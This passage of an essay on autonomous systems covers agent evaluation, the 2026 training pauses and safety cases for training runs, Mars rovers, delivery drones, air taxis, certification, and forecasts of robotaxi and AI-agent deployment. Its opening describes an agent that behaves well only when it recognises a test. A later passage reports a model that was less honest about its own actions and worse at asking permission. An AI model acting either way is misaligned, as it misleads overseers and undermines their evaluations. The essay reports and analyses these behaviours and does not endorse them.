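An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks a rule in 1% of all other tasks. In 3,000 tests it would commit about three violations, so the measured rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognised every test, even a million tests without a violation would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. A driverless car may also do better on a test track than in a city, but engineers can reduce that difference by making the track more realistic. With agents,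 they also have to measure how often the agent recognises a test.

It is also unclear what score would be good enough. Road deaths per mile give car companies a human benchmark, however imperfect, but nobody counts how often office workers delete the wrong file or exceed their authority. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. A claim that an AI system is no worse than such a baseline is therefore weak.

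Lee and colleagues identify another difficulty, which is that a business may build its agent on another company's model, and the supplier can change that model without notice. The business may not know that its test results are for a model it no longer uses. Waymo, by contrast, decides when its own cars get new software.

### The pauses of 2026 and safety cases for training

A driving network can't hurt anyone while it learns from recordings. Agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and they run code and use tools during this training. They can therefore do harm before anyone considers releasing them, and in 2026 developers halted training as well as releases.

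| Start | Company | What it held back | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

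OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and worse at asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Poor reliability and safety, rather than a lack of capability, kept the agent off the market.

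Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company paused pretraining to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), not because of an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

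On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over safety cases for the most advanced AI as nascent.

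The safety case has to cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Under the procedure described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who didn't write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. Developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

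The dissenting report is a good defence against the complacency that weakened the Nimrod safety case. But its author and the leaders who hold a veto work for a company that falls further behind competitors during every pause, so outside checks matter. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but as of late October the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

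The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before it moved to public use. The sequence resembles Waymo's move from test drives to employee rides to public service, though OpenAI approves each stage itself.

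OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

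## Technologies that depend on reliable autonomy

Progress in an enabling technology makes other technologies possible or affordable. Light rechargeable batteries did this for mobile phones, and reliable autonomy could do it for parcel drones and pilotless air taxis. Considering what would happen if a person did the work instead shows how much a technology depends on automation.

| Role of automation | If a person did the work | Example |
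|---|---|---|
| Strictly required | It would be impossible | Landing a spacecraft on Mars |
| Needed for the costs to work | It would cost more than customers will pay | Delivering lunch by drone |
| Merely helpful | It would be slower or dearer, but still worth doing | Inspecting a nuclear site with a robot |

### Mars rovers

Mars is 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. A lander descends from the top of the atmosphere to the ground in about seven minutes. By the time controllers on Earth saw the descent begin, the lander would already be on the surface, so it has to control the descent itself.

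Driving on Mars is less demanding because there is no traffic and a rover can stop and wait. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, has a top speed of about 4 centimetres per second. If it drove 15 metres, sent a picture to Earth and waited 25 minutes for instructions each time, it would cover about 29 metres an hour, compared with 144 if it drove continuously. The real figure would be much lower, because rovers mostly communicate through orbiters that pass over a few times a day.

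Perseverance instead finds its own way around obstacles. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the rover, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) that it has relied on autonomous driving for more than 90% of its journey. Engineers still plan each day and mark areas it must avoid. Its software assesses terrain up to 15 metres ahead and checks the ground under each wheel separately. According to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026), the rover took five years and four months to cover the length of a marathon, while its predecessor Opportunity needed 11 years and two months. Autonomy explains only part of the difference, since Opportunity ran on solar power and often had to save energy in winter.

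Other automation on the mission is helpful but not essential. For more than two years, the ground team fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. On 5 October 2023, the rover began using a planner that adjusts the schedule to how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (Aerospace America, 2026).

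In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models planned two of the Perseverance rover's drives, of 210 and 246 metres, from images taken in orbit. This automated the route planning that people normally do on Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

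NASA could accept autonomous driving on Mars long before regulators accepted it in cities because a rover there can't injure anyone. A bad error could still end a mission that cost billions of dollars.

### Mines and nuclear sites

A robot can keep people out of a collapsing mine or a radioactive building without being autonomous. An operator in a safe room can steer it over a cable or a good radio link with hardly any delay. In November 2024, workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan used a remotely controlled device, similar to a telescopic fishing rod, to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram. The job didn't require autonomy, though more of it might have made the work faster.

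Machines need autonomy where they can lose contact with their operators. Rock and thick concrete block radio signals, cables snag, and mines have no satellite positioning. A drone that loses contact underground must find its own way out or be abandoned. Farrell and colleagues describe tests of a mine drone's automatic return in a laboratory and in simulated mines with obstacles, including people. These tests are useful preparation, but they can't show how the drone would cope with months of dust and damp.

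Pilots routinely fly caged drones inside tanks and tunnels, and operators also use commercial drones that map underground cavities on their own beyond radio range. At nuclear sites, people still control most robots directly. This caution is sensible because a robot that stops may be impossible to recover, and several have been stuck inside Fukushima's reactors for years.

### When a pilot costs too much

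A drone that delivers lunch competes with a person on a scooter. Suppose the courier costs $25 an hour and makes three deliveries an hour, or about $8 per delivery. If the drone takes 15 minutes per delivery, including loading and the flight back, and its pilot costs $40 an hour, the pilot alone adds $10 to each delivery when flying one drone at a time, but only 50 cents when overseeing 20. One pilot can oversee 20 drones only if they rarely need help and seldom need it at the same time.

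Drone delivery is already a business in some places. The American company Zipline has flown blood and medicines to Rwandan hospitals since 2016 and passed a million deliveries worldwide in 2024. Zipline and Wing, which belongs to Alphabet, also deliver shopping around several American cities. Vans and couriers still make nearly all other deliveries.

A pilot is easier to afford in an air taxi, a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically. If the pilot costs $150 an hour and makes three flights an hour with two passengers each, the cost is $25 per passenger. The pilot also occupies a seat that the company could sell. The company can cover these costs with a $150 fare for an airport transfer but not with a $30 fare for a commute, so its need for automation depends on the fare it plans to charge.

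The American companies Joby and Archer designed their first air taxis for a pilot, and neither had finished US certification by the end of 2025. Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is developing a pilotless aircraft, whose current version first flew in December 2025. China has moved faster, certifying EHang's pilotless two-seater in 2023 and allowing operators to sell short sightseeing flights in 2025, with staff supervising from the ground.

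### What two official reports said about certification

The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a 20-year research plan, identified greater use of autonomy as the service's biggest opportunity, partly because staff were its largest cost. It also warned that engineers lacked methods for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). Without these methods, nobody could certify more than fairly low levels of autonomy.

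The difficulty is the number of situations a system can face. A program with just 60 yes-or-no inputs has

2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

possible combinations, and at a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years. The plan said that a solution "may require a decade or more".

Four years later, the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about civil aircraft in *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014). The report lists 14 barriers and identifies four as especially hard: verification and validation, certification, decisions by software that adapts or behaves unpredictably, and trust in such software. The established method of checking software, which examined every logical path through a program, was already hard to apply to complex code. Adaptive software also keeps learning, so the same test can give a different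 result the next day.

The report also described obstacles that had little to do with software. Operators generally needed case-by-case permission to fly an unmanned aircraft in ordinary airspace. Many safety standards protected people on board, so they did little for the people on the ground whom an unmanned aircraft puts at risk.

Airspace access has changed most since then. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration introduced general rules for small drones that stay within their pilot's sight. It certified the first drone delivery company as an air carrier in 2019, and in 2023 it began letting some companies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without observers on the ground. In August 2025, it proposed standing rules to replace most of these individual permissions.

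Engineers have partly avoided the problem of adaptive software by freezing a network before release. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so tests are repeatable, at least until the next update, but freezing does not reduce the number of possible inputs. Proofs now cover some small networks, and aviation regulators have proposed checks on training data, but Farrell and colleagues still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved in June 2026. The Air Force's estimate of a "decade or more" was good, and the work has already taken more than a decade.

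The plan also said that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding autonomous weapons without certifying them. Both Russia and Ukraine have since used drones that guide themselves over the last stretch to a target when jamming cuts the radio link. An army at war may accept a higher failure rate than any airline could. Driverless taxis also reached American streets without a general solution to verification, because federal law didn't require anyone to approve how they drive.

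### Is unreliable autonomy the main obstacle?

A lack of reliable autonomy does not seem to be what holds air taxis back, since versions with a pilot are not common either. Two German developers of piloted air taxis, Lilium and Volocopter, filed for insolvency in late 2024 before either had started a commercial service.

Batteries are a large part of the reason. Suppose an air taxi carries 600 kilograms of batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, or 120 kilowatt-hours in all (the figures are illustrative):

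| Use | Energy |
|---|---|
| Charge left unused to protect the batteries (20%) | 24 kWh |
| Two minutes of hovering at 500 kW | 17 kWh |
| Reserve for 20 minutes of cruising at 120 kW | 40 kWh |
| Left for the trip | 39 kWh |

The remaining energy lasts about 20 minutes, or 65 kilometres at 200 kilometres an hour. Only a third of the battery is used to move passengers towards their destination. Carrying more batteries instead of a 90-kilogram pilot would add a useful 24 kilometres or so, but better batteries would help both piloted and pilotless aircraft.

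Air taxis also need landing sites close to customers, since distant sites would use up the time that flying saves, but people living nearby would hear every flight. A seven-minute flight that replaces a 40-minute drive saves only eight minutes if passengers spend 25 minutes getting to and from the landing sites and boarding. A better autopilot wouldn't solve this problem, so autonomy looks like a later obstacle for air taxis, one that will matter most if companies try to make the service cheap.

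The case for blaming autonomy for delays is stronger for parcel drones, because their costs depend on it. Zipline's experience suggests that the rules were also partly responsible. Its drones were flying themselves beyond their operators' sight in Rwanda seven years before the FAA let the company do so in the United States without observers. But American skies are much busier, and an aircraft with no pilot on board needs another way to see and avoid other traffic. The National Research Council counted this among the most daunting obstacles to sharing airspace. When a rule keeps drones out until they can do this reliably, the delay is partly due to the limits of autonomy.

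Reliability problems have also continued in service. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed at a test site in Oregon after their laser sensors misread the distance to the ground in rain. The software registered the drones as landed and cut the motors in mid-air. In October 2025, two more Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona.

Noise can limit drone delivery even when the drones fly perfectly. Residents of College Station, Texas, complained about Amazon's drones, and the mayor raised objections with the FAA when the company wanted more flights. Amazon closed its site there in 2025, though the complaints may not have been the reason.

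Limited demand is the obstacle to drone delivery that better autonomy is least likely to remove. A van driver who costs $25 an hour and delivers 20 parcels an hour costs $1.25 per parcel. A drone usually carries one light order, and even without a pilot, the company must pay for the aircraft, its batteries and a nearby base. Drones therefore make sense for blood, medicine and hot food, when somebody will pay for speed, but much less for shoes that can arrive tomorrow. Airspace rules and the limits of autonomy have probably done most to delay these urgent deliveries, while demand restricts how far drones can spread beyond them.

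### Three conditions at once

A technology that needs several things at once is less likely to arrive on time than any one of them. Suppose a cheap air-taxi service needs reliable autonomy, better batteries and settled airspace rules, and each has a 70% chance of being ready by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

or 34%. Someone could be optimistic about every part of the plan and still have to bet against the whole.

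The conditions are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, regulators may settle the rules sooner if the autonomy works, and a rich company can invest in meeting all the conditions at once.

| Assumption | Chance that all three are ready |
|---|---|
| Independent, 70% each | 34% |
| Rules 90% likely if autonomy is ready, still 70% overall | 44% |
| All three succeed or fail together | 70% |
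| Autonomy already certain, the other two independent at 70% | 49% |

If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is between 10% and 70%, however the conditions are related. In the last row, even perfect autonomy leaves the service slightly less likely than not, so one breakthrough may achieve little.

Autonomy matters far more when everything else is nearly ready. If autonomy has a 20% chance of being solved and the other two requirements have 90% each, the joint chance is about 16%, and solving autonomy raises it to 81%. Urgent drone deliveries in a town that wants them may be close to this case. Air taxis are probably closer to the first row of the table.

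### Automating the safety work

Automation can also make it faster to show that autonomous systems are safe. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, by Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), is about cars built on RISC-V, an openly published processor design. It argues that engineering work accounts for most of the cost of certification. Teams must work out how each part could fail, qualify their software tools, introduce faults deliberately, assemble the safety case and pay for audits. They repeat some of this after every update.

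Andreasyan and colleagues propose a different kind of machine learning for each of three tasks. A language model would read design documents, draft tables of possible failures, and draft links from each requirement to its tests and to the relevant clause of the standard. A second program would learn which fault to introduce next by comparing how much each test adds to coverage with the resources it requires. A neural network that works on diagrams of connected parts would predict how a fault spreads through a chip. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how much time these tools would save or which failures they would miss.

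Language models also invent things, a risk the paper calls unacceptable in certification if a model works alone. It proposes tying the model's drafts to a database of verified links between requirements and evidence. The database can catch a reference to a test that doesn't exist. It is less likely to catch a real test that doesn't support the claim, such as a braking test on dry roads cited for wet ones. If a draft has 2,000 links and 1% are wrong in this way, it contains 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches nine out of ten still misses two.

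If a program selects the faults that engineers can learn most from, the results aren't a random sample, so the share of faults that the system handles doesn't directly measure its performance in use. Engineers would have to weight each result by how often the fault occurs, as they do with simulated crashes, and they may not know those frequencies for a new chip.

The time saved also depends on how much of a programme is work that software can speed up. If analysis and documentation take six months of a two-year programme, tools that work five times as fast would cut this to about five weeks, but the programme would still take 19 months. The tools would not speed up road tests or questioning by an outside assessor.

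Automated drafting is safest where something independent can check the result. JPL could let a language model plan a drive because engineers can simulate how a rover will respond to the commands. There is no similar check that a model's list of hazards is complete. A simulator can test every hazard on the list, but those tests won't reveal one the model left out, such as a remote agent who gives the wrong answer.

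## Forecasting deployment and judging the forecasts

Driverless cars arrived years later than their makers promised, but sooner than some people expected. Comparing the two groups' records shows which habits make a forecast more accurate. The same habits apply to forecasting robotaxis and software agents over the next few years.

### Who got the dates wrong?

Companies made most of the well-known deployment forecasts. In August 2016, Ford said in a press release that it was aiming for a fully autonomous ride-sharing vehicle in 2021 (cited in *Demand Estimation and Chance-Constrained Fleet Management for Ride Hailing*, 2017). Other companies made similar promises.

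| Date | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | Autonomous ride-sharing vehicle in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | People still drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in mid-2022 |
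| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first service began in 2025, with a monitor in each car |

These companies needed investors, engineers and customers, and promising deployment soon helped attract all of them. Such promises are therefore poor evidence of what the speakers privately believed.

Some outsiders were just as optimistic. In May 2017, the think tank RethinkX predicted that driverless fleets would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030. Waymo's cars now drive nearly 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 16,000 vehicle miles in the country. Also in May 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, opened by saying that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs "over the coming decade", which ends in 2027. The consultancy McKinsey was more careful,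 saying in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. But that forecast is hard to get wrong, because any lower figure also satisfies it.

By 2023, people in the industry were admitting that their forecasts had been too optimistic. Christophe Aufrere, technology chief of the parts maker Forvia, said that five years earlier "we thought that by 2025 we would have significant autonomy in many vehicles" (Schreiber, 2023, *Self-driving car revolution is coming, but slowly*).

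Several specialists had given much later dates. Steven Shladover said in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation wouldn't arrive until 2075. In early 2019, the transport analyst Todd Litman expected half of new vehicles to be autonomous by around 2040 and half of all vehicles by around 2050, according to *Automated Taxi Booking Operations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Nothing has contradicted either forecast so far, but the dates are so distant that this would also be true if these milestones were going to be reached in 2035 or never.

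### A doubter who marks his own predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. His latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), also revisits 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled.

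Bad luck can't explain a result like that. If each forecast had even a one-in-five chance of coming true, and the forecasts were independent, the chance that all 18 would fail is

0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. The executives were probably making the same mistake, and perhaps copying each other's dates, so 18 forecasts that agreed were worth little more than one. Brooks selected the list and judged the outcomes himself, but a more lenient judge would have to accept several of the forecasts to change this conclusion.

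His own predictions mostly take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Event | Brooks's earliest year | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened a service in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 |
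| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | No service |

The San Francisco service is the hardest case to judge. Brooks concedes that it "looks and feels like" what he predicted for 2032 or later, but he doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop exactly where the passenger wants. His objection about the stops has some basis, since his 2018 entry specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, but the entry doesn't mention remote helpers. He also writes that people believe the cars need help every few miles, whereas California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show about one assisted stop for every 25 rides. A neutral judge would probably find the prediction wrong by eight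 years.

"No earlier than" predictions also favour the pessimist. They are wrong only if something arrives before the stated date, so someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would rarely be wrong and would tell us almost nothing. Brooks seems to treat his own dates as closer to best guesses. He calls himself far too optimistic for saying that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, even though slow sales can't make that statement false.

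He has still done much better than the executives, who expected large services by about 2020. More recently, he has been too skeptical. In January 2026, he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten US cities by the end of the year, and it reached 15 metropolitan areas. He also wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla began commercial service with such a vehicle in Austin eight months later, although regulators are still asking whether it is legal.

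### A forecasting tournament and a disputed "yes"

Brooks and the executives rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. A tournament run by the Wharton School and Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, avoided that problem. From July 2017 to August 2018, nearly 1,600 people on a public website gave probabilities on 17 questions about electric and autonomous vehicles and revised them as news came in. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes the results.

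Eight questions concerned autonomous vehicles. The crowd started out optimistic on six of them, and five of the eight turned out against progress.

| Question | Crowd's early view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will General Motors test a car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% yes | No |
| Will the president sign a law exempting more driverless vehicles from federal standards before 2018? | About 30% yes | No |
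| How many autonomous-vehicle crash reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than ten | 26 |
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case before July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes |
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes |

In the other three, Audi did not sell a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam system, no company got a California permit to test without a driver, and developers made between 2,001 and 3,000 copies of Baidu's open driving software. The organisers treated Waymo's launch, the settlement of the lawsuit and the number of copies as signs of progress. But the settlement and the number of copies are weak evidence of when anyone will be able to ride in a driverless car.

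On most questions the crowd corrected itself, though sometimes slowly. California received four crash reports in January 2018, and extrapolating from that month gives 24 for the half-year, close to the actual 26. Yet at the end of April the crowd, which included hundreds of people who were following the news, still thought a total between 10 and 19 was more likely than one between 20 and 29.

On the Waymo question, the crowd's estimate fell from 75% in November 2017 to 15% by early 2018, and stayed there until the organisers ruled on 13 March that the launch had happened. Under the fine print, a service for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program would count, as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. Waymo chose those riders from applicants. It did not let the general public take driverless rides until October 2020, more than two years after the deadline.

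The forecasters were therefore right about the event in the question's title and wrong about the event in its fine print. The effect on their scores was enormous. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcome. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. A forecast of 15% scores

(1 − 0.15)² + (0 − 0.85)² = 1.445

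if the answer is yes, but only 0.045 if the answer is no. One clause about early riders turned an excellent forecast into a terrible one.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the crowd's pessimism to uncertainty, legal liability and public mistrust of the technology. They also report that nearly everyone was more than 80% confident, some in "yes" and more in "no". The two camps may have read the question differently, since forecasts are usually spread more evenly when people agree on what they are predicting.

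The organisers followed their own rules, so the ruling was fair to the participants, but the "yes" is misleading as evidence about deployment. An earlier tournament asked whether Google would announce public testing of its autonomous cars before 2017. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, recorded a "no" because the announcement came on 25 April 2017. That announcement introduced the Early Rider Program, so the organisers treated the same group of riders as testers in one tournament and as the public in the next.

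Three of the four questions on autonomous vehicles in the earlier tournament favoured progress, compared with three of eight in the later one. Kapoor and colleagues cautiously read this as a slight slowdown, but samples this small, with different questions each year, can't really show one. The questions in both tournaments also covered events less than a year away, so they don't test whether the same crowd could have predicted the state of robotaxis in 2026.

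### Dates that keep moving

*Autonomous driving* (2023), by the consultancy Berylls, quotes an old industry joke that the breakthrough is "always five years away". McKinsey's surveys of the industry come close to confirming it.

| Survey | Who answered | Robotaxis at large scale | Average delay since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 75 executives | 2026 or later | – |
| 2023 | Industry decision-makers, number not stated | By 2030 | Two to three years |
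| January 2025 | 91 decision-makers | 2030 | One to two years |

The 2021 figures come from McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* and the 2023 figures from its *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The latest survey is in its *Where to next?*, which gives the 2023 expectation as 2029, a year earlier than the 2023 article suggests. The average delays add up to three to five years over a period of about four years. In January 2025, large-scale robotaxis were still forecast to be five years away, compared with at least five years in 2021.

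Other forecasts in the surveys also slipped. In 2021, respondents expected Level 4 highway driving in private cars by 2024 or 2025, but no carmaker sold such a system in either year. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents' estimates of the investment needed before a first launch rose by 30 to 100%, depending on the use.

The surveys have weaknesses that could exaggerate or hide the trend. Their questions about when something will happen "at large scale" don't specify a number, so two people who expect the same growth can give different years. Whether trucking appears ahead of or behind forecast, for example, depends on whether the milestone is a first route or a viable industry. In 2021, respondents expected driverless freight between highway hubs in 2026 or later, and the first service began slightly early, in 2025. Over the same period, the expected date for fully autonomous trucking to become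 viable moved back to 2032.

The mix of respondents may also have changed. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* gives the 2025 sample as 43 people from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia. Europe has had few driverless services, so a nearly half-European sample could give later dates than one drawn from California and China. European experts interviewed for *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) expected Level 4 to be introduced at dates from 2030 to 2040, although Waymo had offered it in Phoenix since 2020.

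McKinsey sells advice to the companies it surveys, so it benefits when the market seems close enough that they need a strategy now. Its 2025 article ends with recommendations for them. The respondents have interests too. In 2021, those from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established companies, perhaps because start-ups have more need to impress investors, or because optimists are more likely to found companies. Still, McKinsey reported that the dates in its own forecasts had slipped, which a firm concerned only with selling optimism would have avoided.

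Tesla's dates have kept moving. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a paper on sharing privately owned driverless cars, cites a July 2025 Fortune headline in which Musk says that Tesla will start adding cars it doesn't own to its robotaxi network "next year". It also cites an October 2026 Electrek headline reporting that Tesla has delayed unsupervised driving until the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones.

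Adding five years to every forecast would be the wrong response to all this. The World Economic Forum (2025) called past predictions "overly optimistic" and expected robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. Waymo alone now serves 15 American metropolitan areas, and Chinese companies serve others, so even 80 may prove too low, depending on how large a service has to be to count. Uber (2026) says the transition is "happening faster than many people expected". Uber has partnerships with more than 25 developers and wants cities and investors to believe this, but it reasonably describes 2025 for anyone who had given up on robotaxis after Cruise collapsed.

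### The driverless share of ride-hailing

A better question specifies a number, a place and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has a panel of more than 330 experts on AI and its effects, along with 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In 2025, it asked the panel what percentage of US ride-hailing trips Level 4 vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030, and told them that the figure was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024.

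The median expert answered 7.3% for 2027 and about 20% for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project, answered 2.2% and 17.3%. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland began by checking the terms, such as whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before 2030 and whether Tesla would publish its numbers as openly as Waymo. He then looked at how other technologies had spread and settled on a doubling every year:

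0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

The expert medians imply a stranger path, in which the share triples every year for three years, from 0.27% to 7.3%, then grows by only about 40% a year for the next three to reach 20%. Medians of two separate questions needn't describe any one person's view, but a forecaster who plotted both numbers would probably have noticed the sudden slowdown and reconsidered one of them.

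There is now enough data to check these forecasts roughly. Waymo was selling about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. If those were 0.27% of the total, Americans were taking

150,000 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 56 million

ride-hailing trips a week. Against the same total, Waymo's present 500,000 rides a week come to about 0.9%. McKinsey reports more than 450,000 US rides a week at around the end of 2025, which gives a point in between.

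| End of year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 7.3% | |

A year ago, the experts' forecast looked right and Mayland's looked too cautious. Since then, the share has barely grown and is now slightly below the path he forecast. This comparison is rough because "more than 500,000" is a rounded minimum, including Tesla and Zoox would raise the share a little, and the total number of trips may have changed. If Americans now take 10% more ride-hailing trips than in 2024, Waymo's share is 0.8%. None of these corrections would bring the share close to 2.4%.

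Reaching 7.3% by the end of 2027 would take about 4 million driverless rides a week, eight times as many as Waymo sells today. Even if Waymo meets its target of 20,000 cars by then and each still provides 125 rides a week, it would provide only 2.5 million rides, or 4.5%. Tesla and others would have to provide the remaining 1.5 million. Mayland's 2.2% would take about 1.2 million rides a week, which is demanding but possible.

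He thinks the experts went wrong because they expected deployment to keep pace with AI research. He compares capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company has to expand city by city and deal with one set of rules after another. Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Waymo entered new cities, but lost access to freeways twice and ended the year thousands of cars short of its reported target.

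The same progress can look large or tiny depending on the denominator. The investment firm Bond cites an estimate by the data company YipitData that Waymo went from none to 27% of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips in 20 months. The estimate comes from email receipts and covers only paid rides. That share is 100 times the 0.27% that the panel saw for the whole country, though the two figures date from within about six months of each other. People in San Francisco who extrapolate from what they see locally will therefore expect national change much too soon, while people in Cleveland may not expect it at all.

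### Forecasts for software agents

The same panel seems to have made the opposite mistake about software. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The question used METR's time horizons, which measure task length in human working time. The longest time horizon at that point was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts.

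| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year when AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the experts' forecast.

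Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If AI doesn't reach eight hours until the middle of 2030, each doubling will take around three years, whereas the doublings METR has measured so far took months. The experts might still be right if progress slows sharply or if the remaining tasks are much harder. But a forecaster who expects the trend to slow that much should have a specific reason, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 requires a smaller slowdown.

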